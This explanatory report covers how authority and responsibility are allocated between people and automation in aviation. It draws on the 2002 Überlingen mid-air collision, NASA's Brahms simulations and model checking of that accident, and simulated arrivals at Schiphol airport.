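# Authority and autonomy in complex socio-technical systems: assigned roles and actual practice

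## What it means to assign authority, autonomy and responsibility

In *Models for Responsibility Assignment*, Sommerville distinguishes causal responsibility, the duty to make something happen, from consequential responsibility, which determines who gets the blame or the credit. In an office building, for example, a janitor has causal responsibility for checking every two hours, outside working hours, that the doors are locked. A security officer has consequential responsibility for the building's security, so if a thief walks in through an unlocked door, the owners will ask the security officer to explain.

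The building is a small socio-technical system, in which people, machines, rules and organisations together do a job none of them does alone. Airlines, hospitals and road traffic are larger ones. Somebody has to distribute the tasks in each system, and engineers call the designed distribution an allocation. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* treats allocation as the design decision that assigns work to every agent in a team, human or automated. People and machines may then work differently from the design, with good or bad results. Researchers on authority and autonomy study both the allocation and how it is carried out in practice.

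### Three definitions

Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, define authority as the requirement for an agent to execute a task, and responsibility as accountability for its outcome, whether to the organisation, to a regulator or in law. Authority in this sense has little to do with rank, so a janitor who is required to check the doors has authority for that task.

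Ijtsma and colleagues do not define autonomy. Clancey, Linde and colleagues (2013), in *Work Practice Simulation of Complex Human-Automation Systems in Safety Critical Situations*, provisionally adopt a definition from a 2011 NASA research announcement, under which a function or system has autonomy if it can operate without a pilot or air traffic controller intervening. This definition covers only machines, but people also have autonomy, in the wider sense of how far they may act without another's instruction or approval. Sommerville gives the case of three people who have to produce a newsletter and decide among themselves who writes and who does the layout. A junior doctor on night duty has less autonomy. The doctor arranges treatment for patients whose condition deteriorates, but must call a more experienced colleague when a case goes beyond the doctor's competence. The janitor, who has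 a fixed task and a two-hour timetable, has authority but almost no autonomy.

### Authority as a relation between parties

Clancey and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center point out that the word "authority" has another common sense. If a door is marked for authorised personnel only, one person may have the right to go in, and another may have the right to order that person in. Someone with conflicting instructions therefore has to settle both whether they are permitted to do something and whether the person instructing them has the right to tell them to do it.

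On their account, both kinds of authority depend on other actors. A right to act exists because others granted it and can judge how the holder uses it. A pilot is physically able to climb at almost any moment but has no right to change flight level without instructions from an air traffic controller. The controller's right to give the instruction rests on a post in a formal structure, on training and certification, and on rules of procedure, a combination that the sociologist Max Weber called rational-legal authority. This right is limited, because the crew can refuse the instruction, and in some situations refusal is the correct and legal course.

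The parties seldom belong to a single chain of command. An airline crew follows its company's policies, the rules of the state that supervises the company, and the air traffic control agency whose airspace it is crossing. The control centre belongs to a different company under a different government. These rules can conflict even over who commands the aircraft. On one of the two aircraft that collided near Überlingen in 2002, the operator's paperwork named the pilot in the left seat as commander, while a document from the aviation ministry named the instructor in the right seat. The German investigators sided with the ministry. Sommerville gives a milder example from a hospital, where a records manager judges whether nurses keep patient records up to date, but the nurses report to a nursing manager whose concerns are clinical, so updates to the records may be delayed.

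If authority depends on relations of this kind, a machine can hold only part of it. Clancey and colleagues give a technical reason and a social one. The automation they considered worked within a fixed model of the world that its programmers supplied, and could not recognise when an event fell outside its specification. Nor could anyone penalise it or treat it as a member of society with its own obligations. They allowed that the technical reason, which concerned the systems of 2013, might one day cease to apply, but the social reason holds however capable the machine is. Sommerville reaches the same conclusion by considering blame, arguing that only a person, a role or an organisation can carry consequential responsibility.

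The two accounts of authority lead to different kinds of analysis. If authority is an entry in a table, an analyst can list every task, check that someone holds authority for it, and look for tasks that one party performs but another is responsible for. Designers can do this before they build anything. If authority is a relation, even a complete table can be misleading, because the outcome also depends on how each party understands its own position and everyone else's. Clancey and colleagues conclude that authority is not always a mantle that one party takes off and another puts on. In their view, a pilot who hears two contradictory instructions is deciding which information to trust. Their approach requires detailed knowledge of practice, which nobody yet has for a new system. They tried to supply it by simulation, using a model adapted from Pritchett's group.

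### NASA's research task

The two groups also had the same sponsor for this work, NASA's Aviation Safety Program, and the subject took its present form in one of the program's research tasks, called "Authority and Autonomy". Planners at the time expected US air traffic to double or triple by 2025. They were preparing NextGen, a satellite-based control system in which automated systems, controllers and pilots might all define or change an aircraft's path. Proposals ranged from keeping the existing rule, that the pilot always has final authority, to a more controversial one that would let automation take over.

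The 2011 project plan described the problem in terms that apply well beyond aviation. Designers assign roles, and each actor carries them out as it understands them. In operation, the system keeps adjusting to compensate for shortcomings in the assignment and for actors who cannot do what their roles require, and for the sake of capacity, environmental impact or safety. The planners concluded that safety cannot come only from everyone predictably performing an assigned role. A system also needs checks and balances in the form of other people, machines or bodies that can detect or stop an error. These checks make the system resilient, meaning that it can keep working safely through failures and disturbances, including several at once.

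The task was to produce methods for examining assignments early in design and showing where they were incomplete, ambiguous or in conflict. The assignments could change from one situation to the next and apply to several humans and machines at the same time. Existing methods tended either to examine one operator and one display closely or to cover a whole operation with crude models of the people in it. The task did not include deciding what each element should be capable of.

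### How organisations write an allocation down

Regulations contain the most general statements, for instance that the pilot is ultimately responsible for the safety of the flight. Procedures break a goal into steps and name the role that performs each one. A roster assigns a particular person to the role for a shift. Software permissions determine which actions a system will accept from which user. Clancey and colleagues describe how a completed form entitles someone to request a key, an officer with the power to issue keys hands it over, and the key opens the door. Computer systems commonly grant access in similar stages. Unlike the other instruments, which people can ignore as they might a sign, permissions block unauthorized actions directly. However, they determine only who has access, not who is responsible for what happens as a result.

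Even a simple duty takes a good deal of writing. "Responsible for all aspects of building security" is too vague to act on, so Sommerville restates it as goals, such as keeping unauthorised people out of controlled areas. He divides the goals into sub-goals, attaches processes to them, and specifies evidence, for example entry logs and damage reports, that lets someone judge afterwards whether the holder did what was expected. He then looks for six weaknesses in the result:

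- Nobody holds a task, often because the designers thought about normal running and forgot the exceptions.
- Two agents each believe that they hold it and interpret it differently.
- The organisation gave the task to a role and never told the person in the role.
- The holder lacks the competence or the resources.
- The holder has too many duties at once, typically when an exception arrives on top of routine work.
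- The holder is unavailable and has no backup.

An analyst with a good model can find several of these on paper, but some parts of the model go out of date faster than others. As Sommerville observes, colleagues can renegotiate who does what, whereas changing who answers for it requires management and, in regulated work, perhaps the approval of an outside body. A document that no longer shows who does the work may therefore still be binding on who takes the blame.

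### What levels of automation describe

Engineers often describe an allocation with a single number, the level of automation. The best-known scale has ten levels. At the lowest level, the person decides and acts without help. At successively higher levels, the computer suggests an option, carries it out if the person approves, or carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time. At the highest level, the computer decides and acts without involving the person. The scale works well enough as shorthand for how one person and one machine divide a single decision.

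The scale leaves out responsibility. A supervisor who can veto an action and one who can only watch it are at different levels, but both may be equally answerable for the result. The scale also leaves out the other people and machines in the system, although an airliner's crew may be dealing with a controller and several automated systems at once. And it encourages the idea that a step up the scale moves a task from the person to the machine and changes nothing else. According to *A Framework for Analysis of Shared Authority in Complex Socio-technical Systems*, a change of level in air traffic management tends to alter or eliminate human tasks rather than replace them.

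The tasks left to people after automation can make a poor job. So Young Kim, in a 2011 dissertation summarised by Clancey and colleagues, traced many problems of flight deck automation to designers who gave the machine everything it was capable of doing. The crew were left with functions that were scattered across the flight deck and did not form a coherent role. These included monitoring the automation, which studies have consistently found people do ineffectively. Clancey and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by the US Defense Science Board, an advisory body to the Pentagon, which called levels of autonomy counter-productive because the concept "focuses too much attention on the computer" and too little on its collaboration with the operator. *Function Allocation* (2025), a review from Idaho National Laboratory, looked for techniques that give designers more than descriptions of human and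 machine roles.

### The gap between doing a task and answering for it

An authority-responsibility mismatch exists when one agent is authorised to perform a task and another is responsible for the outcome. Ijtsma and colleagues credit the idea to Woods's 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies*, which is about computer programs that give expert advice. Ordinary delegation always produces a mismatch, so a mismatch is not necessarily a mistake. In another of Sommerville's examples, a university admissions officer lets a secretary decide the routine applications but remains answerable for those decisions.

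A mismatch creates extra work, because the responsible party has to obtain information about the outcome, watch the party that is acting, and perhaps intervene. Ijtsma and colleagues distinguish taskwork, which the goal requires under any allocation, from teamwork, which is the coordination that a particular allocation creates. Monitoring is teamwork, so a designer who lists only who performs each task will underestimate what the responsible people have to do. Ijtsma and colleagues measured this effect in simulated arrivals at Schiphol airport.

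With machines the mismatch is hard to avoid, because a machine can take over a task but not the accountability for it. Kim argued that people must stay responsible unless someone can prove the automation safe in all foreseeable operating conditions. While they are responsible, people have to monitor the automation continuously or, where that is impractical, trust it. *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* proposes that analysts of AI systems mark not only the division of functions but also the points where an agent has a choice of action and the points where agents identify the consequences of their decisions. The design documents would then record both halves of a mismatch.

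### The gap between the assigned and the executed role

Even if the allocation on paper has no flaw of this kind, people may not follow it. French ergonomists studied the difference between prescribed and actual work in the 1950s, and Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, traces today's vocabulary to André Ombredane and Jean-Marie Faverge's 1955 book, *L'analyse du travail*. In that vocabulary, "work as imagined" means people's stated or unstated assumptions about how a job should be done, and "work as done" means how they actually do it, on one occasion or routinely.

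Hollnagel considers the difference unavoidable because people who write procedures have to assume that they know the working conditions and can keep them within narrow limits. Makers of computer chips and pharmaceuticals come close to such control, at considerable cost, but airlines and air traffic control cannot. Planning from a distance widens the difference. People who plan their own day quickly notice when the plan fails, and they change the plan or the work. Managers and procedure writers get little of that correction because they plan for others, at another time and place and often from old information.

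Clancey and colleagues call departures from procedure that stay within the rules improvisations. Workarounds bypass a step that the system requires, breaking a rule in a way that everyone concerned has come to accept. Management traditions going back to Frederick Taylor's time studies regarded any departure as less effective. Hollnagel objects that this habit draws attention to the departures that precede accidents and away from the identical adjustments people make on days when nothing goes wrong. He would find out what shapes the work and keep its variability within acceptable limits, rather than force practice to match the procedure or rewrite the procedure to match practice.

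Hollnagel argues persuasively against perfect prescription, though in a short magazine essay with no measurements. The weak point is the idea of "acceptable limits", because somebody has to set the limits and notice when practice has crossed them. That is hard when practice changes in small steps, as in what the organisational scholar Scott Snook called practical drift.

### The gap between nominal authority and the ability to act

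A person who tries to carry out an assigned role as written may still be unable to affect the result. Someone who is held responsible for an outcome without enough authority, information or time to change it is in a double bind. This can happen even when no machine is involved. Sommerville describes a manager who has to cut a department's costs while a central office makes all the staffing decisions.

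Woods applied the expression to people who work with automated advice. He imagined a program that asks its user for data and then recommends a solution. The user is responsible for the outcome and can in principle override the recommendation, but Woods doubted whether that authority existed in practice. Users who can only accept or reject the advice may come to reject all of it, finding or inventing reasons to call the machine unreliable. Or they may accept all of it because the penalty for wrongly overruling the machine is too high, and so give up the decision for which they remain accountable. Woods noted that people who refer a problem to a human specialist generally avoid this difficulty because they pass on the authority and the responsibility together.

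A mismatch can exist without a double bind, although Kim's account ties the two closely together. A security officer who can read the door log and send the janitor round again has a mismatch but is not in a bind. The bind begins when the person responsible lacks the means to intervene. Woods quotes an account of integrated circuit design in which a program lays out the wiring but leaves five wires for the engineer to connect. The engineer does not know why the program placed the components as it did, and has to think the whole problem through from the beginning. Over time, people who no longer make decisions themselves may also lose the skill they need to spot a bad one.

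Woods's program was hypothetical, and he admitted that very little was known about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions. His case rested partly on earlier observations of the same dilemma with simpler decision aids and among operators who supervised automated control systems. He proposed that machines provide evidence for a person's decision instead of finished answers. This works only under certain conditions. In analyses by Woods and Robert Sorkin, a person working with an automated monitor could do better or worse than the monitor alone, depending largely on the person's workload and on how readily the monitor raised an alarm. When a monitor was biased towards reporting events or towards missing them, the value of its evidence fell rapidly, even if it was a sensitive detector.

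## The Überlingen collision, 2002: a controller and an automated system give opposite orders

An airliner's collision-avoidance system gives its pilots a few seconds to respond, whereas the advice programs that Woods described left their users time to think. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev TU154M flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a DHL Boeing 757 freighter flying from Bergamo to Brussels. The wreckage fell near Überlingen, on Lake Constance in southern Germany, and all 71 people on both aircraft died. An air traffic controller in Zurich and the collision-avoidance system had given the Tupolev crew opposite orders, and the crew had followed the controller.

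Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) led the inquiry. Its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) identified two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew descended when the collision-avoidance system had instructed them to climb. The report also identified systemic causes. The international rules for the system were incomplete and partly contradictory, and managers in Zurich had for years tolerated a night shift with only one controller working.

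### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last line of defence when controllers and crews have failed to keep aircraft apart. It needs no equipment on the ground. An onboard computer interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, radio devices that reply automatically with data such as altitude. The computer uses the delay in the reply to calculate the other aircraft's distance, and the antenna to determine its direction. TCAS covers about 40 nautical miles ahead and 9,000 feet above and below, and every second it recalculates the time until the two aircraft are closest together.

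At cruising height, TCAS issues a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") when that time falls below 48 seconds and the predicted vertical gap is too small. The pilots should then look for the other aircraft and prepare to act, but should not manoeuvre yet. At 35 seconds TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". If both aircraft carry the system, their computers coordinate the advisories so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". TCAS does not fly the aircraft, and its calculations assume that a pilot will start to climb or descend within five seconds, building up to 1,500 feet per minute. If that is not enough, TCAS calls for 2,500 feet per minute. It gives no resolution advisories close to the ground, a limit that applied in the 2025 collision at Washington.

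A resolution advisory tells the pilot what to do, and Woods distrusted systems that hand people a finished answer in this way. The BFU defended it, arguing that a pilot has no better basis for a decision in the time available and that discussing the order with a controller could use up the time needed to carry it out.

The advisory also interrupts the controller's authority. A controller normally keeps aircraft apart by giving instructions. Under the procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, once an aircraft leaves its assigned path to comply with a resolution advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other traffic affected by the manoeuvre. If the crew reports the manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. The controller becomes responsible again after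 acknowledging the crew's report that it is resuming, or has resumed, its clearance.

The controller stops being responsible for an aircraft when it starts to manoeuvre, but in 2002 he learned of this only if a pilot had time to radio him. The manufacturers had built an automatic link to the ground into TCAS, but nobody had activated it. A controller could therefore go on giving orders in good faith to an aircraft for which he was no longer responsible. *Aviation Safety*, a 2013 conference paper by Rungta, Brat and colleagues from NASA's Ames Research Center, argues that the methods used to certify TCAS treated it as equipment that controls an aircraft. TCAS instead gives the pilot instructions, which override the controller's.

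### The last two minutes

Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet and approaching each other at right angles. The times below are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | An automatic alert warns controllers at Karlsruhe, a neighbouring German centre, of the conflict. |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory in both cockpits. The aircraft are about 10 nautical miles apart. |
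| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. The instructor on board tells the pilot to descend before the message ends. |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev pilot pushes the control column forward. At the same moment, TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. |
| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the order to climb. The instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
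| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it. |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster. |
| 21:35:13 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft is ahead to their right at 36,000 feet. It is ahead to their left and already lower. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports a TCAS descent. The controller does not hear it. |
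| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster. The copilot again points out the order. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The Tupolev crew had known about the other aircraft for more than two minutes. They first saw it on their TCAS display when it was about 27 nautical miles away, and spent much of that time trying to work out its position and height. In the BFU's view, they expected to have to take avoiding action, so the order to descend made sense to them. They were already carrying it out when TCAS instructed them to climb.

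Five men sat in the Tupolev's cockpit. The instructor, who was the company's chief pilot, was supervising the pilot at the controls. The copilot, who had no official function on that flight, sat behind them. He noticed the error and spoke up twice but had no authority to correct it. Six seconds after the order to climb, the pilot briefly pulled back on the controls. The investigators thought he might have been reacting to TCAS or to the copilot, but was more likely moderating a descent that had begun too sharply.

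The Boeing's copilot had left his seat for the lavatory twelve seconds before the first alert, but the captain still began descending within the five seconds that TCAS allows. The crew reported the descent 23 seconds after the TCAS order. The BFU considered this generally too late, though other transmissions had blocked the frequency until then.

Either order would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had acted on the same one. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter for the BFU and found that the first pair of TCAS advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately. The BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. But the Boeing crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev crew followed the controller, so both aircraft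 descended at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart in height.

The controller could not see this happening. His radar display refreshed every twelve seconds and first showed the Boeing's descent at 21:35:24. By then he had seen the Tupolev start down, assumed that he had solved the problem, and turned to another aircraft. *Review of the BFU’s Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) reconstructs the timeline from the perspectives of both crews and the controller, which is useful because each party had different and incomplete information.

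### The Zurich control centre on paper and at night

The duty roster assigned two controllers and two assistants to the night shift. One controller, the radar executive, gave instructions to aircraft. The other, the radar planner, compared flight plans with the traffic and warned the executive of upcoming conflicts. The senior controller also took over some duties from the supervisor and the system manager, who normally finished at about 21:00.

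In practice, once traffic thinned out, one controller went to rest in a lounge out of calling distance and usually came back in the morning. No official procedure permitted this. The controllers had arranged it among themselves to make the nights more comfortable, and management knew. On 1 July the second controller left at about 21:15, and one of the assistants left ten minutes later. The remaining controller was then executive and planner for the whole of Zurich's airspace, as well as acting supervisor and, to some extent, system manager. The remaining assistant was not qualified to control traffic.

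Neither controller knew that a delayed Airbus A320 was still on its way to Friedrichshafen, a small airport whose approaches Zurich handled. The centre's manual required an approach controller to give such a flight unrestricted attention, so the A320 by itself made a second controller necessary. The controller had to manage it from an adjacent workstation, with a different radio frequency and a radar screen set to a different scale, so he rolled his chair back and forth between the two workstations.

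Technicians had meanwhile begun about six hours of work to rearrange the sectors of the upper airspace. It affected three of the controller's aids:

- The radar went into a fallback mode, which no longer matched new aircraft automatically with their flight plans. The required horizontal separation rose from 5 to 7 nautical miles.
- The visual version of the short-term conflict alert, which warns a controller up to two minutes before aircraft come too close, stopped working. The audible version sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the control room heard it, although later tests found no fault.
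- The main telephone system went out of service at 21:23. A technical defect then disabled outgoing calls on the backup, and the controller tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen on it.

The telephone failure took up attention that the Zurich controller needed for the two airliners and cut him off from other people who could see the danger. From 21:33:36, the Karlsruhe controllers tried eleven times to call Zurich. Had the first call succeeded, it would have reached him more than a minute before the TCAS alert and just before 21:33:49, the last moment when an ordinary instruction to descend could have kept the prescribed separation. The main telephone system became usable again at 21:34:37, but nobody told him. Karlsruhe could in theory have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but its controllers were not allowed to intervene in Zurich's area without first coordinating with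 the controller they could not reach. The BFU thought a broadcast would have caused confusion and very probably would not have prevented the collision.

Two people in the room could also have helped the controller. One was a member of the centre's management, there to coordinate with the technicians, and the other was an extra system manager. Nobody had explained their roles to the controller, who assumed he had taken over the system manager's job. He first refused to let the technicians switch off the main telephone system, which he needed, but gave way a few minutes later when the departing system manager asked again. The written instructions for the work did not explain what each workstation would lose. The controllers had not read them, but the BFU thought this made little difference.

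In May 2001 the same controller had let two aircraft come too close while he was running a sector alone. The Swiss investigators attributed this partly to his misjudgement and noted that he had no colleague to back him up. The company held a 30-minute debriefing, of which it kept no record, and added a distance scale to the controllers' radar screens, but it did not restore the second controller. On the night of the collision he was again alone, and the fallback mode had also removed the distance scale.

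Hollnagel's objection to judging a practice only by the accident that follows it applies here, because the arrangement had worked for many years. But the arrangement depended on quiet traffic and working equipment, and the managers who tolerated it had set no conditions for calling the second controller back. Skyguide, which operated the centre, accepted criticism that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

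### What the manuals told each crew

The Boeing crew had fairly clear instructions. Their operator's manual required them to follow a resolution advisory at once and never to manoeuvre against it. They could disregard it only if they had positively identified the other aircraft and were certain that they did not need to change path. They had also practised the manoeuvre in a simulator, in a programme based on guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

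The Tupolev crew's manual could be read as both supporting and prohibiting what the instructor did. One passage described obeying air traffic control and keeping a visual lookout as the most important means of avoiding a collision, with TCAS as an additional instrument. A table listed the response to "climb, climb" under the heading "Recommendation to the crew". But another page prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory.

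The crew's training did not make up for the ambiguity. Four of the five men had completed a TCAS course with 40 hours of theory and eight hours of practice, but their company had no simulator fitted with the system. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, so they also had little experience of using it. In the first half of 2002, the pilot at the controls had made twelve flights abroad in aircraft equipped with TCAS, and the instructor had made four.

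The official guidance was itself unclear. One ICAO document left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. Another warned that they must not manoeuvre against an advisory, but the warning appeared in an annex made up mainly of technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide, on which operators based their training, called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller came first. A leaflet from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities told pilots with conflicting instructions to follow TCAS, but neither operator's country belonged to that body. Rungta and colleagues summarise the regulations as giving priority to TCAS, which makes the position in 2002 sound more settled than it was.

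Bahrain, Russia and Switzerland recorded positions that differed from the German report, and Clancey and colleagues review all three. Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, broadly accepted the findings but wanted less emphasis on individuals and more on Skyguide's management failures, which the BFU had already named among the systemic causes. It also criticised the teamwork in the Tupolev's cockpit.

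Russia argued that its crew could not reasonably have climbed after the controller told them about traffic at 36,000 feet, and that the Boeing crew had a real chance to avoid the collision because they could hear him directing the Tupolev down. The controller's information did mislead the Tupolev crew about where to look, but he gave it about 17 seconds after the TCAS order to climb, when the instructor had already decided to follow the controller. The Boeing crew would have had to infer from a message to another aircraft that their own TCAS order was wrong, and the system depends on pilots obeying it without that kind of deliberation.

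Switzerland pointed out that the Tupolev had descended below the 35,000 feet assigned by the controller. At the collision it was about 110 feet below that altitude and still descending. The BFU agreed that the crew had begun to level off too late and too slowly. Levelling off in time might have prevented contact, but the two aircraft would still have passed much closer than any separation standard allows.

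### NASA's simulation of the accident

The detailed record made Überlingen a useful test case for NASA's research on authority and autonomy. Clancey's group modelled it in Brahms, a language for simulating how people work. A Brahms model contains people, tools, buildings and vehicles. Each simulated person has beliefs, which may be false, and a set of activities that start when particular conditions hold. The model also places people in space, so a controller has to move to the other workstation to use its radio. The program updates the state of the world and everyone in it at every tick of a simulated clock.

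The researchers built the model in stages. They began with one aircraft following its flight plan, then added the second and delayed it to confirm that the actual flight paths produced a collision. Next they added radar, controller handovers and TCAS. They then added the late Airbus and the methods the controller used when the telephone failed: asking the assistant for another number, discussing alternatives, and finally telling the pilots to contact Friedrichshafen themselves. After that they added the conflict alert, and then removed the second Zurich controller. They could create a different scenario by changing any of these conditions, or beliefs such as whether TCAS should overrule a controller.

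To simulate the accident itself, Rungta and colleagues set the equipment and staffing as they had been that night and ran the model ten times. The runs differed only in how long people and machines took to perform their activities. The researchers counted a vertical gap of less than 100 feet as a collision.

| Runs | When the controller intervened | Next step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Before the traffic advisory | The Tupolev was already descending, so TCAS told the Boeing crew to climb | No collision |
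| 9 | Between the two advisories | The Tupolev started down 5 seconds before the resolution advisory | Missed by more than 200 feet |
| 5, 8 | Between the two advisories | The Tupolev's autopilot disengaged as the resolution advisory came | Collision |
| 4, 7 | Between the two advisories | The Tupolev started down 4 or 5 seconds after the resolution advisory | Missed by just over 100 feet |
| 6, 10 | About 10 seconds after the resolution advisory | The Tupolev flew level while the Boeing descended | Missed by more than 600 feet |

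The pattern arises because TCAS avoids making aircraft cross in height, so it sends the higher one up and the lower one down. The BFU found that the Tupolev was about 50 feet above the Boeing before the real advisories, so TCAS told it to climb. If the Tupolev had started down early enough to be clearly below the Boeing, TCAS would have told it to descend, as the controller did. In the simulations, a much later instruction was also safer than one between the two advisories, because it left the Tupolev level while the Boeing moved away. A controller without that information could not have known in which few seconds an instruction would be dangerous.

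The ten runs show that the outcome could depend on a few seconds. They don't show how likely a collision was, because two collisions in ten runs is too small a sample and the model's distribution of timings was not measured. The simulation also did not independently confirm how the aircraft came together. The researchers controlled both descents with data from the accident, so a collision was bound to follow when the timing matched. The safe outcomes in runs 6 and 10 depended on an assumption that the Tupolev crew would ignore TCAS and continue in level flight. As the researchers acknowledge, nobody knows what the crew would have done without the controller's instruction, and they might well have climbed.

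The order of events also differed. In all ten runs, the controller finished handing the Airbus over to Friedrichshafen after the resolution advisory, but the researchers placed the real handover before the traffic advisory. The runs therefore missed a sequence that was relevant to judging how much the Airbus contributed to the collision.

### Checking more of the possible sequences

Rungta and colleagues looked for such gaps with model checking, a technique that systematically explores a model's possible behaviours instead of sampling them. If a telephone call and a radar check can each be short, medium or long, a simulation run covers one combination of durations, while a model checker covers all nine. The number of combinations grows quickly with more activities, and the durations of some activities in the Überlingen model varied by several hundred seconds.

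The team's earlier software stored every state it had reached, which took too much memory for a model of this size, so they modified the Brahms program to work through the paths one at a time without storing all visited states. A single path still took about 15 minutes, and they estimated that generating all of them would take weeks, so they restricted the search to the shortest, middle and longest duration of each activity.

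About a third of the paths ended in a collision. In some of these, the Airbus was handed over before the traffic advisory and the other two aircraft still collided, a sequence that did not occur in the ten runs. In other paths with an early handover, the controller noticed the conflict and resolved it. The researchers concluded that the Airbus could make matters worse but was not the sole cause, and they pointed out that no one was acting as supervisor during the maintenance work. The paths support the conclusion about the Airbus, but the one about supervision rests mainly on what investigators found out about Zurich.

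The one-third collision rate is not the probability of an accident, because the search weighted a very short telephone call the same as a typical one and left out every duration between the three chosen values. It also assumed that people's beliefs changed in a fixed way, without random errors. The researchers planned to add random errors, along with the possibility of working telephones or a second controller. They deliberately set up the version they checked to reproduce the accident, so its collision rate is a poor guide to the risk on ordinary nights at Zurich.

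### The rule and the reversal

The BFU concluded that TCAS could work only if crews followed a resolution advisory without delay and then told the controller. ICAO amended its operating procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The amendment settled the question that the Tupolev's manual had left open. Keeping the controller informed was a separate problem, and in 2013 Clancey and colleagues still described an automatic link from TCAS to the control centre as a proposal.

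Some crews may not follow a TCAS advisory even when a rule requires it, so engineers also changed how the system responds when this happens. Both aircraft carried version 7, which could already reverse its orders during an encounter, but only if four conditions were met. At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first resolution advisory, and at least four had to remain before the predicted collision. The predicted gap after a reversal had to be more than 100 feet and larger than the gap if the orders stayed the same. The aircraft also had to be more than 100 feet apart already in the new direction. These limits prevented frequent changes of order, which would have damaged pilots' trust in the system. Over Überlingen, the two aircraft descended at such similar heights that they never met the last condition.

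A modification to TCAS known as CP 112 existed before the accident. Eurocontrol re-ran the encounter with it and found that TCAS would have reversed its orders. It would have ordered the Boeing crew to climb while the Tupolev continued down, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing crew had obeyed. A later form of the change became part of TCAS version 7.1, which airlines were still installing in 2012. From December 2015, European Union rules required that version on airliners already in service.

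## Simulated arrivals at Schiphol: the monitoring work that an allocation creates

The Brahms model of Überlingen drew on a detailed accident report, but designers of a new procedure have no such record. According to *Analysis and Synthesis of Allocations of Authority and Responsibility* (Bhattacharyya, 2016), they usually rely on expert judgment and on trials with pilots and controllers. Experts draw on experience and rules of thumb, which may not carry over to an unfamiliar system. Trials test the procedure properly, but they come so late that large changes are difficult.

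Pritchett's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a fast simulation for designers. Ijtsma and colleagues used it to study aircraft landing at Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, and to find out how much extra work different divisions of authority and responsibility would create for crews and controllers.

### Three aircraft, one controller and eight blocks of tasks

In the simulation, one aircraft approaches the runway from the west and two from the east, the second 60 seconds behind the first. The two streams merge before landing. An aircraft that isn't following another makes an optimum profile descent, a smooth descent along an efficient path. An aircraft that is following another adjusts its speed to keep a set interval between them. In some runs the western aircraft asks to land first, as a medical flight might, and the other two have to take a longer route to arrive behind it.

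Three flight crews and one air traffic controller share the work. Each of these four agents represents people together with their equipment, so either the pilots or the flight management computer may perform a task assigned to an aircraft. The researchers grouped the tasks into eight blocks and drew up five allocations.

| Block | Typical tasks | Allocations that give it to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
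| Vertical profile control | Start the descent, land | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Aircraft configuration | Set the flaps, lower the landing gear | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Lateral control | Steer towards the next waypoint | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Speed control | Enter the commanded speed | 3, 4, 5 |
| Lateral profile management | Choose the next waypoint | 4, 5 |
| Vertical profile management | Give clearance to descend | 5 |
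| Speed management | Work out what the speed should be | 5 |
| Unusual situations | Decide the landing order, lengthen a route | 5 |

Allocation 3 comes closest to present practice, in which the controller decides and the crew carries out the instruction. The extremes are deliberately unconventional. Under allocation 1 the controller does everything, including lowering the landing gear, and under allocation 5 the aircraft settle the landing order themselves. The researchers used the same five patterns for authority and for responsibility and tested all 25 combinations.

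### How the simulation adds monitoring

The software, called Work Models that Compute, describes the work separately from the agents, so researchers can reassign a task without rewriting it. The program keeps a list of actions ordered by due time. It takes the first action, passes it to the agent with authority for it, and returns it to the list with a new due time if it has to be repeated.

When the program passes an action to an agent, it also looks up which agent is responsible for the outcome. If the two differ, it creates a monitoring action for the responsible agent, due immediately afterwards. The researchers therefore don't have to list the monitoring duties in advance for each of the 25 pairs. The monitoring actions in this study were placeholders with no content. Each counted as one more piece of work and showed that the responsible agent needed information at that moment.

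The five allocations in the table above give the aircraft 0, 3, 4, 5 and 8 blocks, and each one includes all the aircraft's blocks from the one before. The number of mismatched blocks in a pair is therefore the difference between the number of blocks the aircraft perform and the number they answer for.

| Blocks the aircraft perform | Answer for 0 | Answer for 3 | Answer for 4 | Answer for 5 | Answer for 8 |
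|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
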